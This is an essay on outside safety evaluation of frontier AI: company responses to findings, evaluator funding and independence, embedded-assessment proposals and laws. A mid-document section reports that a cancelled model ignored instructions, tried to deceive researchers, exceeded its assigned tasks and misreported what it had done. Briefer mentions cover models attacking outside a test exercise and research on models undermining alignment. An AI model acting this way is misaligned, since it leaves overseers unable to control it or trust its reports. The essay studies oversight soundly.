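The study measures what companies publicly credit to outsiders, but they may do much more in response to outside findings. They would have addressed 23% of all the significant risks if they had quietly dealt with one in ten of the 154 findings, and 57% if they had quietly dealt with half. The count alone can't rule out either possibility.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to say nothing about an outside finding. Describing a repair can show attackers where to look next, especially if the repair is partial. A change may also have several causes, so crediting one evaluator would be misleading. A company might reasonably decide that a finding was wrong or that another safeguard already covered the risk.

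However, developers have a reason to publicize fixes, because crediting a government institute with one makes them look responsive. If they had fixed most of these problems, there would probably be more posts like OpenAI's. The shortage of such posts is some evidence of inaction, but not enough to treat 86% as the share of risks that companies ignored.

Developers also say outside evaluation has purposes beyond finding problems to fix. The Frontier Model Forum presents it mainly as a way to confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement a company's expertise. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI used specialists' scores as part of its assessment of how much the models could help a novice carry out a biological project. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does.

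An outside finding can influence a launch without leading to a specific repair, for example by persuading a company to adopt a higher risk rating. This is a fair defence of how companies use evaluations in general, but a weaker one for the 179 findings in the study, because companies should remedy significant hazards or explain why they aren't doing so.

The same problem would make it hard to compare developers. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to a specific model, and only nine of those had one by launch. The companies may have tested others privately. A developer that publishes so little would rank low in a count of documented responses even if it fixed every fault.

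Evaluators could learn much more by repeating their tests. If a later version still has the fault, the developer either did nothing or tried a repair that failed. If the fault is gone, the developer may have fixed it deliberately or by accident. Even a small random sample would help. For example, if evaluators retested 30 of the 154 findings and found 15 of the faults gone, that result and the 25 documented responses would together put the share of significant risks resolved between about 41% and 73%, with 95% confidence.

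Retesting can't show why a fault disappeared, so researchers would also need to ask the people involved. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, also relied on public documents, and its authors think they probably underestimated how much companies do. They suggest surveys or interviews to uncover private practices, and incident reports and enforcement records as independent evidence. Interviewing only developers would favour the companies' version, but researchers could ask each evaluator the same questions and compare the answers.

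### A release that OpenAI's own tests stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. OpenAI expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on long tasks without human help. But the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

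OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards. Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

None of the outside findings described so far led a developer to cancel a release. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic retrained the model and launched it. Internal findings probably have more influence, because a company's staff can test a model throughout its development, often before the company has announced dates and made plans. They can also take results directly to the people who decide.

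Still, one cancellation doesn't show how often internal findings stop a release, because nobody outside a company knows how many internal warnings it has overruled. OpenAI overruled at least one when it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. The cost of stopping a release also affects the decision. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so it could cancel an update and still have a new model to sell. Cancelling GPT-6 Astra would have been much more expensive.

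Outside findings may also have influenced the decision. By then OpenAI had AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside its assigned exercise, and METR and Redwood's report on similar behaviour in the Hugging Face hack. But OpenAI had its own reasons to worry about models exceeding their authority, and the press accounts attribute the decision only to its internal tests.

### Whether outside evaluation does more harm than good

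Some critics who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction object to outside evaluation even when evaluators do it well. They argue that a finding of danger protects people only if someone has to act on it, and that almost no rules require this. They also say evaluators accept that a company may continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. The critics think the burden should be on the company, because experts disagree about whether the technology could be catastrophic and evaluators admit that they can't certify a model as safe. They add that evaluation has absorbed money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for binding limits.

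In an online debate about these arguments, one sympathetic reader also worried about favourable results. If an evaluator tells people who know little about AI that a model can't yet cause some catastrophe, they may become complacent about the next model.

Others replied that the European Union, several American states and South Korea now have AI laws, and that evaluators' work had often helped to get them passed. They also thought that good tests make further laws more likely, because legislators can more easily make an existing voluntary safety test compulsory than require one that nobody has invented.

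One reply was that evaluators hadn't shifted the burden of proof. A new product is normally legal until lawmakers restrict it, so the public has to make the case for regulation anyway. For example, American drug companies once sold more or less what they liked, and lawmakers tightened the rules over decades. Since 1962, after public outcry over a drug disaster, manufacturers have had to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it.

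The Belfer Center results support the critics' first point, since policymakers took binding action in only one case. They don't show that campaigning would have achieved more with the same money, or that evaluators delayed any law. The drug example is a good answer to the claim that evaluators created the present burden of proof, but it doesn't address the concern that companies may use favourable evaluations to justify going ahead.

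The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* makes a narrower version of that criticism, warning that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This seems a better description of the danger, because it ties the danger to how the system works. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) says evaluations need to be combined with tools such as incident reporting and monitoring after release.

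### How other industries compel a response

In other industries, a company usually can't decide alone what happens after an adverse finding. An essay in Fortune (2026) gives two examples: Boeing can't decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem may fly, and drug companies don't have the final say on whether their trial results are good enough. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

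Oversight bodies can compel a response in several ways. When inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) find problems at a drug factory, they leave the company a written list of them. The company has 15 business days to reply if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding whether to issue a formal warning. The FDA can also inspect the factory again, and it can ask a court to let it seize products or to order a halt to production.

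The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, has no power to order repairs. But when it sends a safety recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether it will adopt the recommendation and, if not, why. A similar duty for AI developers would show whether a developer had failed to act on a finding or just hadn't reported what it did, without giving evaluators power over releases. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar for gpt-oss when it published its reasons for rejecting some of its reviewers' recommendations.

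Another approach deals with companies' worry about publicising their weaknesses. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, inspectors' criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls become public only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. An AI developer under such a rule could repair a safeguard without revealing the flaw to attackers, but it couldn't keep the finding secret if it did nothing.

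Proposals for AI contain some of the same elements. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending an evaluator's full findings, including confidential material, to both the company and an oversight body, which could hold the company to its corrective action. The public would get a shorter statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. Charnock and colleagues suggest embedded evaluators could recommend a deadline for fixes and check whether the developer has made them.

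Some of these powers won't transfer easily to AI. A drug inspector and a manufacturer can usually agree on what a contaminated production line looks like, but AI evaluators and developers may disagree about whether misbehaviour in a simulation shows a real danger. A duty to reply with reasons therefore seems more suitable for many findings than an automatic ban. The deadlines would also have to be shorter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so with a 90-day deadline, a reply about a fault found at the first launch could have arrived after the second.

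## Who pays the evaluators, who sets their terms and what the law requires

Requiring developers to answer adverse findings would achieve little if evaluators had reasons to soften those findings. An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who decides what it can see, who controls the wording of its report, and whether it can publish without permission. An evaluator may be independent in only some of these respects. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it had to let Anthropic redact its assessment of Anthropic's research. Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark with OpenAI's money and needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding.

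### Where the money comes from

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to their funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. Other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some developers fund organisations that help evaluate their models.

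A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplies most of the money, and the concentration is significantly greater than chance would produce. Few donors take an interest in such a specialised field, so this doesn't show that the evaluators are biased. But evaluators that look separate may depend on the same donor, and several could lose funding at once if that donor changed its priorities. The figures cover only disclosed funding.

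METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations and individuals. It says it refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees, though it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

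Taxpayers fund government institutes such as AISI and CAISI, so a developer can't threaten their budgets by taking its business elsewhere. Governments have their own interests, though, such as attracting AI investment, and the institutes still need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. AISI also helps fund METR, a nonprofit.

Anthropic has chosen to pay one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Together, that averages at least $400 million a year, far more than METR's budget. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead a team that red-teams Anthropic's models, assesses their alignment and tests their safeguards.

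Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better than funding its evaluator itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). With pooled funding, several companies would pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose the evaluators. A single company could then no longer punish an evaluator by ending its contract, although the industry would still be paying.

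The fee may matter less to Accenture than its sales of services built around Claude. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

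### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

Evaluators that take no payment can still depend on a developer for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, sets out the terms that METR agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited chains of thought, and gave METR private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided what non-public information could appear in the public report.

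The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. In some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

Until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

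METR acknowledges that it accepted these terms because it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this need affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but an evaluator in METR's position may hold unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones.

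These concessions show why refusing payment isn't enough to make an evaluator independent. A company may not invite back an evaluator that offends it, and donors can't provide access to an unreleased model.

### Personal ties and effective altruism

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections among AI companies, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent evaluation. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman doubts that putting a nonprofit between investors and evaluators removes the investors' influence, and asks how people would regard oil company inspectors with similar backing.

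Many of these organisations have received money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

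METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to evaluating its models. These are reasonable answers about competence, but they don't settle whether the public will trust the results. The test in METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have materially less trust in the assessment.

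The two charges also point to different biases. Someone who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it, whereas someone who believes that AI could be catastrophic may be too ready to find danger. Both biases could affect the same evaluator, and they would not necessarily cancel out. Publishing the evidence helps against both because people with other views can then check the conclusions.

The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for independence, AEF-1, but Bak-Coleman argues that it has large gaps. Its checklist covers jobs that evaluation staff hold with the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not jobs they recently left or may soon take. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

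Both gaps have mattered in practice. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment of Anthropic's research speed, yet the correct answer to the checklist's question was "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. Another METR staff member had recently left OpenAI before working on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. That former job doesn't appear in the report's checklist.

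AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar that developer's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company, in April 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't bar Goodfire from working as an assessor for OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

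Banning everyone with past ties to developers would exclude many of the people who know how their models work. American heart associations let members of their medical guideline panels who have a relevant tie to a company, including one that makes a competing product, join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Evaluators could likewise let a former employee explain a developer's systems while others decide what the report concludes.

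### Proposed standards for embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026, the same day that Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, the forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) makes five demands:

1. Evaluators should be independent, with full control of their text. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
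2. Each company should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only for narrow reasons and within a time limit, and must let evaluators speak directly to the board.
4. Companies shouldn't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should survive them.
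5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

On a plain reading, Accenture fails the first condition because of its Claude business. Anthropic's rule is looser. It bars evaluators from holding equity in Anthropic or depending on it, and a firm of Accenture's size could plausibly meet it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, so Accenture won't be its only evaluator.

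In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment |
| How should they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with a stated reason for any refusal |
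| How long should the work last? | It should be continuous |
| When should extra investigations happen? | After serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules agreed beforehand on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What should the public see? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with only narrow redactions |
| Who should act on serious concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

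The developer would also have to publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. Outside findings usually get no such reply now. Charnock and colleagues propose that the most serious unresolved concerns eventually go to a government body as well.

They accept that embedded evaluators will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and that the work takes up staff time. Companies could reduce the risk to trade secrets by supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. Early results suggest that the benefits can outweigh these drawbacks. In METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, one person spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

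*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Each higher level gives the auditor more access and relies less on trust. Such labels would be useful because "independently evaluated" can now describe both Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra and METR's much longer investigation of Anthropic's research.

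### What OpenAI has agreed to

OpenAI's first embedded assessments fall short of these proposals. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

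These projects are substantial compared with most pre-release testing, but each has a fixed length and a defined subject. OpenAI's chief executive had promised outsiders employee-level access. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The terms do allow Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine.

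OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but without a deadline a company could delay a report indefinitely, which would amount to a veto. The forum's letter asks for a time limit on redactions for much the same reason.

Better access won't by itself give the public better evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, for example, was heavily redacted, so the public can see only part of it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluation results are useful.

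The Center for Democracy and Technology is more concerned that assessors will look at the wrong things. It points to a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. The centre doesn't oppose outside assessment, and Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the article, signed the forum's letter three days after it appeared.

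### What the law requires

A law can give evaluators access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, and it can require developers to publish findings or act on them. The main European and American rules do only some of this.

| Rule | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | What must developers publish? | Must they respond to findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for companies that sign, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to deal with the risk | They must act if they judge the risk unacceptable |
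| California's SB 53 | No | A safety framework, and how far outsiders helped assess a new model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | A safety framework | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | A safety framework | The audit duty doesn't itself require it |

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes furthest on testing the models themselves. Companies that sign it must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". They can skip this for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early enough and still can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself. The Commission can also fine the models'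 providers.

Developers send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, so officials may see findings that the public doesn't. The developer initially judges whether a risk is acceptable, and the code doesn't require it to respond to each evaluator's recommendations.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, to say how involved outside evaluators were. A developer could comply by reporting that it had used none. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to follow California's approach more closely, takes effect in January 2027. Both laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but neither gives outside evaluators a right to test a model.

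Federal evaluation depends on the developer's consent. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements gave the government a regular route for testing, but no power to compel it or to block a release. In 2026 companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. "Partner" could mean anything from a few days of testing to permanent access. OpenAI presents its November pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention its chief executive's stronger promise.

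Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of these American measures that requires outside review. Like California's law, it requires large developers to explain in a published framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Each developer must also "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance with that part of the law. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations, not whether its models are dangerous. A developer that promises little in its framework could pass the audit without doing much, and earlier research found many such promises too vague for outsiders to check.

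The word "retain" also suggests that developers will choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois would then guarantee that an outsider audits each large developer every year, but auditors who wanted to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient.
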